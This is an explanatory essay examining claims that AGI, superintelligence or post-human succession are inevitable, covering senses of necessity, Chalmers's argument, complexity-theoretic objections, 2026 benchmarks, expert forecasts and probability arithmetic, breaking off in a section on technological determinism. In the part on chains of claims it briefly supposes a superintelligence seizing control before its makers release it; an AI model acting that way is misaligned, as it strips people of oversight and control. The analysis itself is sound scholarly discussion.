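# Whether AI and post-human life are inevitable, and how to assess such claims

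## What does it mean to call AI or post-human life inevitable?

Many people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) believe that its future course is already fixed. They expect machines to match and then exceed human intelligence, and some of them expect humans to give way to those machines or to altered human descendants. Such an expectation becomes a claim of inevitability when someone adds that nobody can prevent the outcome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits the first published claim of this kind to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity" was bound to come, after which change would be too fast for human affairs to continue as before.

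Recent claims of inevitability come from people who work on AI. Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies creating powerful AI, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for the automation company Mechanize, say that AI agents able to replace human workers completely "will inevitably be created".

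The three statements share the word "inevitable" but make different claims. Sutton is talking about who will hold power, Amodei about whether a certain machine will exist, and Barnett and colleagues about work. Amodei also writes "probably", which seems at odds with "inevitable". Evidence for one claim may not be evidence for another, so it helps to separate them before asking whether any is true.

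### The things people call inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do, but some definitions are stricter than others. The 2025 paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* requires AGI to be able to carry out any cognitive task a human can, while Fisher and Severini require only that it match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. One could argue that the systems of 2026 already meet the looser definition, in which case the prediction of AGI has come true and there is no need to call it inevitable. Under the stricter definition, a system that failed at even one cognitive task humans can do would not be AGI.

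*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes this point much further. It treats general intelligence as relative to a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. Unless a speaker states these, the paper argues, "AGI is inevitable" has no definite content and so is not even false. That seems too strict for a machine that beat people at everything, since it would count as AGI under any sensible weighting. But AI has so far produced systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, and whether such a system counts as AGI can depend on which tasks are chosen.

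Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual field. The usual source for this definition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats. Bostrom wrote of "any intellect", which could include an enhanced biological brain, though most writers on the subject mean machines.

Post-human life means beings that descend from humans or from human technology but are no longer human, such as machines, radically altered people, or "uploads" (human minds that run as software). Succession means that control over the future passes from humans to AI or to post-human beings, and Sutton uses the word for both. He remarks that people seem free to regard AIs as their offspring or as something alien, so two observers could watch the same succession and disagree about whether humanity had ended.

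Speakers often conflate the following five claims, which begin with the one that requires the fewest assumptions.

The least demanding claim of inevitability is that AGI will exist, which a single working system would make true. For that to happen, AGI must be possible and someone with the means must keep trying for long enough.

Superintelligence also requires that progress not stall near the human level. The best-known reason to expect further progress is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine about as able as themselves, that machine builds a better one, and so on. This process continues only if each round succeeds.

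Wide deployment of AI also depends on cost, law, demand and trust, which have little to do with intelligence. Amodei distinguishes capability from deployment in a footnote. He thinks AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away in a technical sense, while many of its effects on society could take a few years longer. Others don't make this distinction clearly. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, reports that William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA told senators the genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone can obtain published AI algorithms. His argument is about the spread of existing AI and does not bear on whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

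Humans will lose control only if AI systems hold or acquire real power and people are unable, or no longer willing, to take it back. Deployment alone is not enough, since people use plenty of powerful machines that they can switch off. For post-human beings to replace humans altogether, humans must die out, stop having children, or change into something that is no longer human. Loss of control does not guarantee this, because a world run by machines could still contain billions of people, well or badly looked after.

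Confidence falls with each claim in such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first claim a probability of 95 per cent, and gives each later claim 95 per cent if the one before it comes true. The fifth then has a probability of 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. This calculation leaves out shortcuts, which would raise the figure. Heavily augmented humans might replace ordinary ones without any AGI, and a superintelligence might seize control before its makers released it. Still, someone who has shown that AGI is coming would need a separate argument for each step in between to show that humanity will be replaced.

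### Four things the word can mean

People use "inevitable" in different senses, as well as about different things. In its strongest sense it means necessary, that is, that the alternative is impossible. *Nature and history*, Jeroen Bouterse's doctoral thesis at Leiden (2016), distinguishes kinds of impossibility using examples about Julius Caesar. Caesar could not both cross the Rubicon at a given moment and not cross it at that moment, because logic forbids it. He could not fly over the river by his own strength, because the human body forbids it. He also could not wear a watch, because of what we know about ancient Rome, although a watch would have worked in 49 BC.

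An event is logically necessary if its absence would be a contradiction, and physically necessary if its absence would break a law of nature. AGI is not necessary in either sense. Thinking machines may well be physically possible, but an asteroid that ended civilisation next year would end AI research without breaking any law of nature. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, perhaps comes closest to asserting necessity. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, the growth of intelligence follows a law that has held since the Big Bang, and the singularity is humanity's "destiny". Critics have replied that this is closer to religion than to science.

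A more modest version of the claim is conditional, saying that the outcome is bound to happen if something else holds. Philosophers of science use "inevitable" this way about discoveries. On a definition that Kidd (2015) discusses, a correct scientific result is inevitable if any other properly resourced and rigorous investigation of the same subject would also have reached it. The definition doesn't require that the investigation itself was bound to take place. According to Fisher and Severini, Bostrom treats the coming of "posthumanity" similarly. He names two conditions, that current trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and he thinks both are likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini call this a weak form of the belief that AI will transform society, and call Vinge's and Kurzweil's unconditional version the strong form.

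A conditional claim can be trivially true if its condition already assumes the outcome. "AGI will arrive if research continues until it succeeds" is true but empty. A useful condition is one that an observer could check without waiting to see whether AGI arrives, such as a stated level of spending kept up for a stated number of years. Kidd cautions that what counts as proper resources and proper methods is itself a product of history and could have been different, which applies to AI too.

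For anyone deciding what to do, the sense that matters most is practical inevitability. An outcome is practically inevitable by a certain date if its probability stays near 1 under every feasible course of action. In symbols, let F be the set of courses that people could feasibly take, and let P(E | a) be the probability of the outcome E if they took course a. Then E is practically inevitable when P(E | a) is close to 1 for every a in F. An ordinary forecast is a different quantity. It averages over the courses, giving each a weight according to how likely people are to take it:

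P(E) = Σ P(a) × P(E | a)

An outcome can be very likely and still preventable. Suppose a hundred boats fish the same lake, and at the present rate the fish will run out within ten years. An owner who stays ashore changes nothing, because the other ninety-nine take what she leaves. If all hundred halved their catch, the stock would recover. But the owners distrust each other, and a forecaster who knows them puts the chance of such a pact at one in a hundred. She therefore puts the chance that the fish will run out at 99 per cent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0). That may be an excellent forecast, but the owners could still prevent the loss by acting together, since they have the means and the knowledge to do so.

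So a claim of practical inevitability depends on whose actions go into F, and on what "feasible" means. If a pact does not count as feasible merely because the owners are unlikely to sign one, then every confident forecast of human behaviour becomes a claim of inevitability. If everything physically possible counts as feasible, almost nothing that depends on people could be inevitable. A reasonable middle course is to count an action as feasible if the actors have the means to do it and a realistic way of agreeing on it, whether or not anyone expects them to do it. "Realistic" is vague, and a good part of the disagreement about AI is over which ways of agreeing are realistic.

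Amodei's essay illustrates the shift. He writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Both claims are about what some actors cannot prevent by stopping on their own. On whether everyone could stop together, he writes that he does not see how anybody could persuade the authoritarian countries to do so, given the value of the technology and the lack of any real means of enforcement. He may be right, but that is a judgement about diplomacy and verification, and the simplicity of the recipe for AI, which he also stresses, does not settle it.

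Finally, people say "inevitable" when they mean very likely. This is harmless in conversation but misleading in an argument about policy, because a high probability may already depend on nobody trying to change the outcome. Amodei's "probably inevitable" coherently combines likelihood and inevitability. It means that probably no available choice would have made a difference. Someone could think it 70 per cent likely that AGI is practically inevitable and 95 per cent likely that it will arrive, since it might also arrive if people could stop it but don't.

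### Necessity as insensitivity

Historians ask the same question about past events, whether they had to happen. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed an answer that is useful for most of this debate in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). On her account, historical necessity is a matter of degree. An event is necessary to the extent that it is insensitive to initial conditions, meaning that it would have happened even if the circumstances leading up to it had been different. It is contingent to the extent that a small change in those circumstances would have produced something else.

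Bouterse represents possible histories as lines running from left to right, with the distance between two lines showing how different those histories are at that moment. History is contingent where lines that begin close together spread apart, and tends towards necessity where lines that begin far apart converge. This distinction does not depend on whether the world is deterministic. Even in a fully deterministic world, where each line has only one possible continuation, neighbouring lines may spread apart. Someone who believes that every event has a sufficient cause can still think that there might have been no First World War if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the attempt on his life in June 1914, or that the war was coming anyway, because histories in which he lived also lead to it.

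The assassination shows that an outcome can be insensitive to many small changes and still be preventable by a single large one, which someone may have the power to make. Mykola Bakaiev, in a master's thesis on historical necessity, notes that six assassins were waiting for the archduke and that Gavrilo Princip shot him only after two others had failed. The archduke's death was therefore insensitive to any one man's nerve or aim. But Bakaiev argues that having many possible causes makes an event hard to prevent, not bound to happen. If the archduke had cancelled his visit, all six assassins would have gone home.

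Ben-Menahem's notion of historical necessity differs from practical inevitability. Hers concerns variation in the circumstances, whether or not anyone could have brought it about. Practical inevitability concerns only what people can still do from now on. Suppose that several laboratories in several countries could each build AGI. Its arrival would then not depend on whether any one of them went bankrupt, a leading researcher died, or an experiment failed. That would be good evidence for a fairly high degree of historical necessity, but it would not show whether an agreement among all the laboratories or their governments could stop AGI.

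Necessity of this kind can also build up over time. Bouterse describes a believer in contingency as someone who thinks the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because many paths open in 1915 had since closed. Amodei's remark about the transistor is a claim of this type. He implies that nearly all histories branching off after the transistor lead to powerful AI, and adds that one might put the starting point even earlier, at the control of fire. Whether he is right depends on what would have happened on paths that nobody took. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016), Ben-Menahem argues that evidence can confirm or disconfirm statements about what would have happened.

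She also grants that these statements are sensitive to how one describes the event. This matters a great deal for AI, because a vaguer description covers more ways the event could happen and so makes it more inevitable. "A large war between European powers in the first half of the twentieth century" is much harder to avert than "a war that begins in the summer of 1914". Similarly, "some machine, some day, that reasons as well as a person" could come about by many more routes than "a superintelligence built by an American company before 2030".

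Descriptions of the past can have the same effect. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tells the story of AI as humanity learning to melt sand, arrange it into chips and run energy through it until intelligence comes out. The paper objects that starting the story so far back makes AI look like a natural development, when particular firms with particular investors decided to build it. Both descriptions are accurate, but Altman's supports, at most, the belief that somebody would eventually make something like it, not that these firms had to do so in these years.

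### By when?

A claim of inevitability with no date is nearly impossible to disprove. In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (31 August 2026) complains that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen in that much time. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, because of thermodynamics. He suggests putting a number of years before the word, as in "AGI is 5-inevitable" or "superintelligence is 10-inevitable". This also keeps people from moving from "eventually" to "therefore now", which he regards as the central fallacy.

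Whatever is 10-inevitable is also 20-inevitable, since an outcome that must arrive within ten years has arrived within twenty, but the reverse does not follow. The smaller the index, the stronger the claim. A dated claim can also be checked once the date arrives. The historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini count as a forerunner of Vinge, extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would look like a straight line to infinity. We can now compare that prediction with the record. Vinge's claim that the singularity must come somehow, by a process he called unpredictable and unimportant, cannot be tested this way.

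Borretti thinks the indexed claims are false. He argues that only a couple of firms are at the frontier, that they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it a little, and that such a concentrated industry is easy to regulate. This argument has some force for the next five or ten years but less for the next fifty, because we can't infer the cost in 2076 from the high cost today. Borretti also places China in the race alongside the United States, so regulating two companies in one American city would not be enough even in the short run.

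Specifying dates also narrows some disagreements. Barnett and colleagues concede that bans can delay a technology, but deny that a ban can keep an overwhelmingly useful one away forever. Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. All four writers could be right if determined governments could hold the technology off for a decade or two but not forever. The remaining dispute would be over how long a delay could last and what it would be worth.

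### What a claim of inevitability has to specify

Anyone who says that AI or post-human life is inevitable should therefore specify what exactly is inevitable, by when, on what condition, and despite whose efforts to prevent it. Here is how the three statements quoted at the beginning compare on these four points.

| Claim | What | By when | On what condition | Against whose efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
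| Sutton, speaking to Patel | Control passes to AI or to augmented humans | No date | That humanity still has no unified view of how to run the world | People and states acting separately |
| Amodei | Somebody creates powerful AI | No date in the claim itself, though he thinks one to two years possible | The invention of the transistor, long since met | Any one company, or all the democracies; he sees no way to bring in the rest |
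| Barnett and colleagues | AI agents that can replace human workers completely | In the long run | That economic incentives keep their present force | Governments that ban or restrict it, which can only delay it |

None of the speakers set out to state a condition, so the entries under "on what condition" are partly reconstructions. Sutton's condition comes from the first of his argument's four premises, that no government or organisation gives humanity a common point of view. If his argument depends on that premise, his claim of inevitability applies only to a divided humanity and does not cover a world whose main powers had agreed on a limit.

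## Is human-level AI possible, and how likely is it ever to arrive?

The least demanding claim of inevitability is that AGI will exist. This could be false because AGI is impossible to build, or because nobody ever builds it even though it is possible. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly argued about whether AGI is possible. Forecasters have to allow for both ways the claim could be false, but they seldom say how much of their doubt comes from each.

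### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes one of the most careful arguments for expecting human-level AI. He counts a system as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. His first premise is that such a system will exist "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. Two further premises lead from there to superintelligence. For this argument he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a machine that acted intelligently would count even if it had no inner life.

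Chalmers supports this premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He argues that people will before long be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. Such an emulation would be AI, so there will be AI unless something prevents people from using this ability.

Opponents have attacked every step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose held that no computer could emulate human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. John Searle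 and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps to steer the brain and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for a version this strong, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

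The second step is probably the weakest. Chalmers argues that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes, but this shows only that an emulation is possible in principle. He relies on the general progress of science to show that people will be able to build one within centuries, and that progress may or may not extend to a brain of some 86 billion neurons.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He mentions the replies that evolution needed enormous luck or that its history was too complicated for anyone to repeat, but still thinks the argument makes a reasonable initial case. The appeal to luck is harder to dismiss than it looks, because anyone who asks whether evolution was lucky must live on a planet where it succeeded, however rarely that happens.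 Our existence is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, though it is much better evidence that ordinary matter can think when it has the right arrangement.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back a long way, or people might decide that they do not want such machines and stop the research. A lack of capacity is not a defeater, so if AI never came because human minds were too weak to design it, the premise would be false. A critic who heard Chalmers speak, writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. The published definition rules out this reading, which would make the argument nearly empty.

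Chalmers admits in a footnote that the boundary is still blurry in one place. Suppose human-level AI needed more electricity than any civilisation could supply. We could be described either as having the capacity but being in unfavourable circumstances, or as never having had the capacity. Chalmers's premise holds only under the first description.

Chalmers's conclusion is therefore conditional. Prinz (2013) describes superintelligence as likely but not quite inevitable on this argument, because its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are. Two of Chalmers's three examples of defeaters, disinclination and active prevention, are human choices. An argument that sets these aside cannot show that AI would arrive in spite of them, which is what practical inevitability requires. Chalmers acknowledges that nothing internal to AI can exclude the defeaters, and his own credence in human-level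 AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half".

### A proof that learning cannot get there

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that the mind is a form of computation but deny that anyone could build one by training a machine on data. They present their argument as a mathematical proof. They target the gap in Chalmers's second step between what is possible in principle and what anyone could do in practice.

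Their result concerns computational intractability. A problem is tractable if some procedure can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time instead doubles with each unit of size, a problem of size 20 takes about a million steps. One of size 100 takes about 10^30 steps, which would take roughly 40,000 years on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second.

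The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create a program that behaves like a human. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that humans might show in them. The examples contain no errors and no bias. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The standard for success is also very low. A program A passes if

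Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them would be human-like, a program that chose at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), where n measures the complexity of the situations. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learning method may even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

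Van Rooij and colleagues then link this task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives a source of paired data, x and y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short and efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which. This sounds easy, but it is intractable, as van Rooij and colleagues infer from a theorem of Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. (Strictly, this rests on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept and nobody has proved, namely that the problems they call NP-hard have no efficient solution.)

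Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient way to learn human-like behaviour. The solver could run it on the paired data, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and test the best resulting program on fresh data. If that program beat chance, a perfect one must exist, and if it did not, almost certainly none does. Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

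Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who says the search for human-like AI is bound to succeed in practice must have a procedure that would find it in a realistic time, and their theorem shows that no such procedure exists. They infer that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which impresses people without coming close to human cognition.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which uses the letter D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn every such distribution, which researchers have known in broad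 terms since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is among the distributions that no method can learn efficiently.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The proof would be the same if Dr Ingenia wanted to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to test image recognition, yet machines learned to do that in 2012. It would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. A problem can be hard in general but easy in particular cases, and human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, someone learning to predict human chess moves can ignore every illegal move.

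Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes some patterns that no machine could learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this argument. People have little working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to define human-like behaviour precisely and deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to look for some patterns before others. Image recognition, for example, improved rapidly when researchers found a design whose biases suited images.

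Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people. The same point is supported by the fact that children learn to behave like humans from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that a child begins with a human brain, but they would then be conceding that the right starting point makes the task feasible. Whether engineers can find such a starting point for machines is an open question. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite either, and he agrees there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. We may never find good inductive biases for training it.

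The theorem also concerns only the imitation of human behaviour, which AGI does not require. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing like humans.

### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith use a different argument to reach a more sweeping conclusion, that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* makes explicit a further premise, that building AGI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.

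They apply this very widely. Simon (2023), who identifies the claim about complex systems as the linchpin of the book, reports that they also use it to rule out machines that master human language and to dismiss mind uploading as a waste of time. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they think it is impossible to engineer a machine that would rival even a crow. Smith grants there that machine learning can outperform humans in confined settings where rules determine everything, but he denies that it can discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as the brain does every day.

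*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply published in *Cosmos + Taxis*, makes two objections to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The first is that they have shown at most that a perfect model of the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and they have not ruled out other kinds of theory. The second is that a perfect model may be unnecessary. The weather is also a complex system, and no computer can predict where a particular storm will be in three months, but weather models still produce storms that behave like real ones. Uploading a particular person would require something close to an exact copy, but that requirement doesn't apply to an AI that isn't meant to reproduce anyone.

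A deeper difficulty is that Landgrebe and Smith's argument assumes AGI has to emulate a brain. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting it until it performs well, without writing down a model of human thought and often without understanding how the network succeeds. Evolution also produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. Their argument therefore applies mainly to Chalmers's emulation route and hardly at all to the evolutionary one.

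### What the systems of 2026 show

By October 2026 AI systems could do much that critics had expected to take far longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about half a per cent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that this model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the same model had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The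 best score on an earlier version of that tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025.

AI's ability to do longer and less tidy work is harder to judge. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put one model at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure beyond that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

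These findings strengthen one part of Chalmers's case. He named machine learning as one of several possible routes to AI, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, a claim that would be hard to make today. But we cannot predict from test scores whether a war will interrupt the research or governments will forbid it, so the defeaters are unchanged.

The results neither refute nor support van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which is about matching human behaviour in situations of growing complexity, while a benchmark is a finite list of tasks scored for correct answers. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that rigorous tests would show that existing systems are unlike humans, and a program that solves research-level mathematics could still be unlike them. A later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, still objects that AI researchers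 have a history of mistaking artefacts for minds. The results do make the objection less important in practice, because employers who replace a mathematician with a machine are unlikely to mind that it makes different mistakes.

Smith's claim about rules holds up less well. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games are not told the rules, and a machine now discovers many of them, so brains are not the only things that can find unstated rules. Smith could fairly reply that a small computer game with fixed rules is still a confined setting, and that he meant any activity in the open world. The scores don't measure whether a machine could live as a crow does, finding food and avoiding cats in a city it has never seen.

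### What forecasters expect

A forecast of AGI depends heavily on how the forecaster defines it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions along several dimensions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee, which requires a body, while other definitions exclude physical tasks. Definitions also differ on whether a machine must use human-like processes or only achieve the required results.

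In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about the arrival of AGI. By the institute's demanding standard, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the panel's median probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80 per cent. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, while "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

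The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it is not the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. A single forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. For that forecaster, AGI would become more likely than not at a later date, once 62.5 per cent of the conditional probability had accumulated (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). Medians from a whole panel do not combine so exactly, but the date would still be later than 2050.

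The other 20 per cent covers the possibility that AGI never arrives, but also the possibilities that it arrives after 2100 or that it exists and the panelists cannot agree that it does. The last is a real possibility because definitions of AGI vary so much.

AI Impacts, a research group that released its newest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, tested the effect of wording in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The two questions look almost equivalent, but the combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Because the change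 in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, neither date is a very firm guide to when machines will have these abilities.

In that survey, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, which rules out some of Chalmers's defeaters. They combined the answers by fitting to each person's probabilities a type of smooth curve that always climbs to 100 per cent eventually, so the method could produce a median date but not a probability that human-level AI will never arrive.

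A median forecast date for AGI gives little information about how likely AGI is ever to arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and regards it as certain by 2060. Another also gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2050, but thinks that if it has not arrived by then, the whole approach must have failed and nothing will replace it. Both have a median date of 2050, but the first thinks AGI is certain to arrive eventually, while the second gives it only even odds.

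Expert forecasts are good evidence that people who have thought about AGI take its arrival this century seriously and are not certain of it, but they are poor evidence about the more distant future, which few of those people were asked to consider. Fisher and Severini report the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood rather than in technical knowledge. They also note that we can infer little for certain from current AI about a system that does not exist yet. Experts can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

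### The arithmetic of "eventually"

People often argue that if AGI is possible and there is some chance of it each year, it must come sooner or later. The simplest version of this is sound. If the chance is p in every year, the probability that AGI has arrived after n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent after 69 years and 99 per cent after 459 years, which is 2095 and 2485 counting from 2026. It approaches 100 per cent as the time allowed increases without limit.

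But the calculation assumes that nothing can permanently prevent AGI. Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an event that would, such as human extinction or a collapse from which technology never recovers. One of the two will happen eventually, and AGI is twice as likely to come first, so its chance of ever arriving is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005), or two thirds. This result depends on the obstacle being permanent. If the only obstacle were a ban that lasted a hundred years and then lapsed, leaving the yearly chance at 1 per cent as before, AGI would be delayed but no less certain to arrive eventually.

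The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance does not shrink. It might instead start at 5 per cent, perhaps because investment is very high, and then fall by a tenth of its value every year as money runs out and the easier ideas fail. The yearly chances would then be 5 per cent, 4.5 per cent, 4.05 per cent and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure for all the years gives about 0.60, so AGI would have about a 40 per cent chance of ever arriving, even though its yearly chance never reaches zero.

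| Yearly chance of AGI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| Constant 1%, with a permanent rival at 0.5% | 9% | 35% | 52% | 67% |
| 5%, falling by a tenth each year | 28% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The three cases give nearly the same probability of AGI within the next fifty years, but very different probabilities that it will ever arrive. So someone with a good forecast for 2076 still does not know whether AGI is bound to come. The dwindling case even looks the most favourable at first, so it is risky to infer inevitability from a few years of rapid progress.

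In general, if we leave permanent rivals aside and no single year makes AGI certain, its eventual arrival is certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. A constant yearly chance of 1 per cent meets this condition, whereas the dwindling chances add up to only 0.5. Even when the condition is met, AGI can take a very long time to arrive. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent in the first year, half of 5 per cent in the second, a third of 5 per cent in the third, and so on, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but the chance that it has arrived does not reach 50 per cent for more than half a million years.

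All this assumes that AGI is possible. Someone who is only 80 per cent sure of that must multiply every figure in the table by 0.8, and should become less sure as time passes without success. If the chance of success were a constant 1 per cent a year when AGI is possible, 69 years of failure would reduce her confidence that it is possible from 80 per cent to about 67 per cent. Chalmers reasons similarly about the early AI optimists. Their predictions were often not unreasonable at the time, but he thinks the failure of those predictions should change our expectations.

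Nobody knows which pattern the yearly chances of human-level AI arriving will follow. They could also rise as knowledge accumulates and computers become cheaper, and the progress of 2026 suggests they may have risen lately. Bostrom's conjecture that all important possible technologies will be obtained, as long as research does not effectively cease, assumes that the chances will not shrink too fast. The history of earlier inventions offers some evidence on whether that assumption is reasonable.

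## Does the history of technology show that inventions come when their time comes?

People who expect AGI to arrive whatever anyone does often appeal to history. They argue that an invention appears once the necessary knowledge and materials exist, and that if one inventor fails, another soon succeeds. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path people do not choose, that it dictates how people work and live together, or both. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, someone might think that somebody was always going to build AGI, but that governments can decide what it does to jobs.

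### A fixed path and a fixed effect

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, examined the two claims separately. He believed that production technology does follow a sequence, in which the steam mill had to come after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity. People cannot apply knowledge they lack, and a new machine also depends on what other industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder when they wanted an engine that did useful work, because precise metalworking hardly existed yet.

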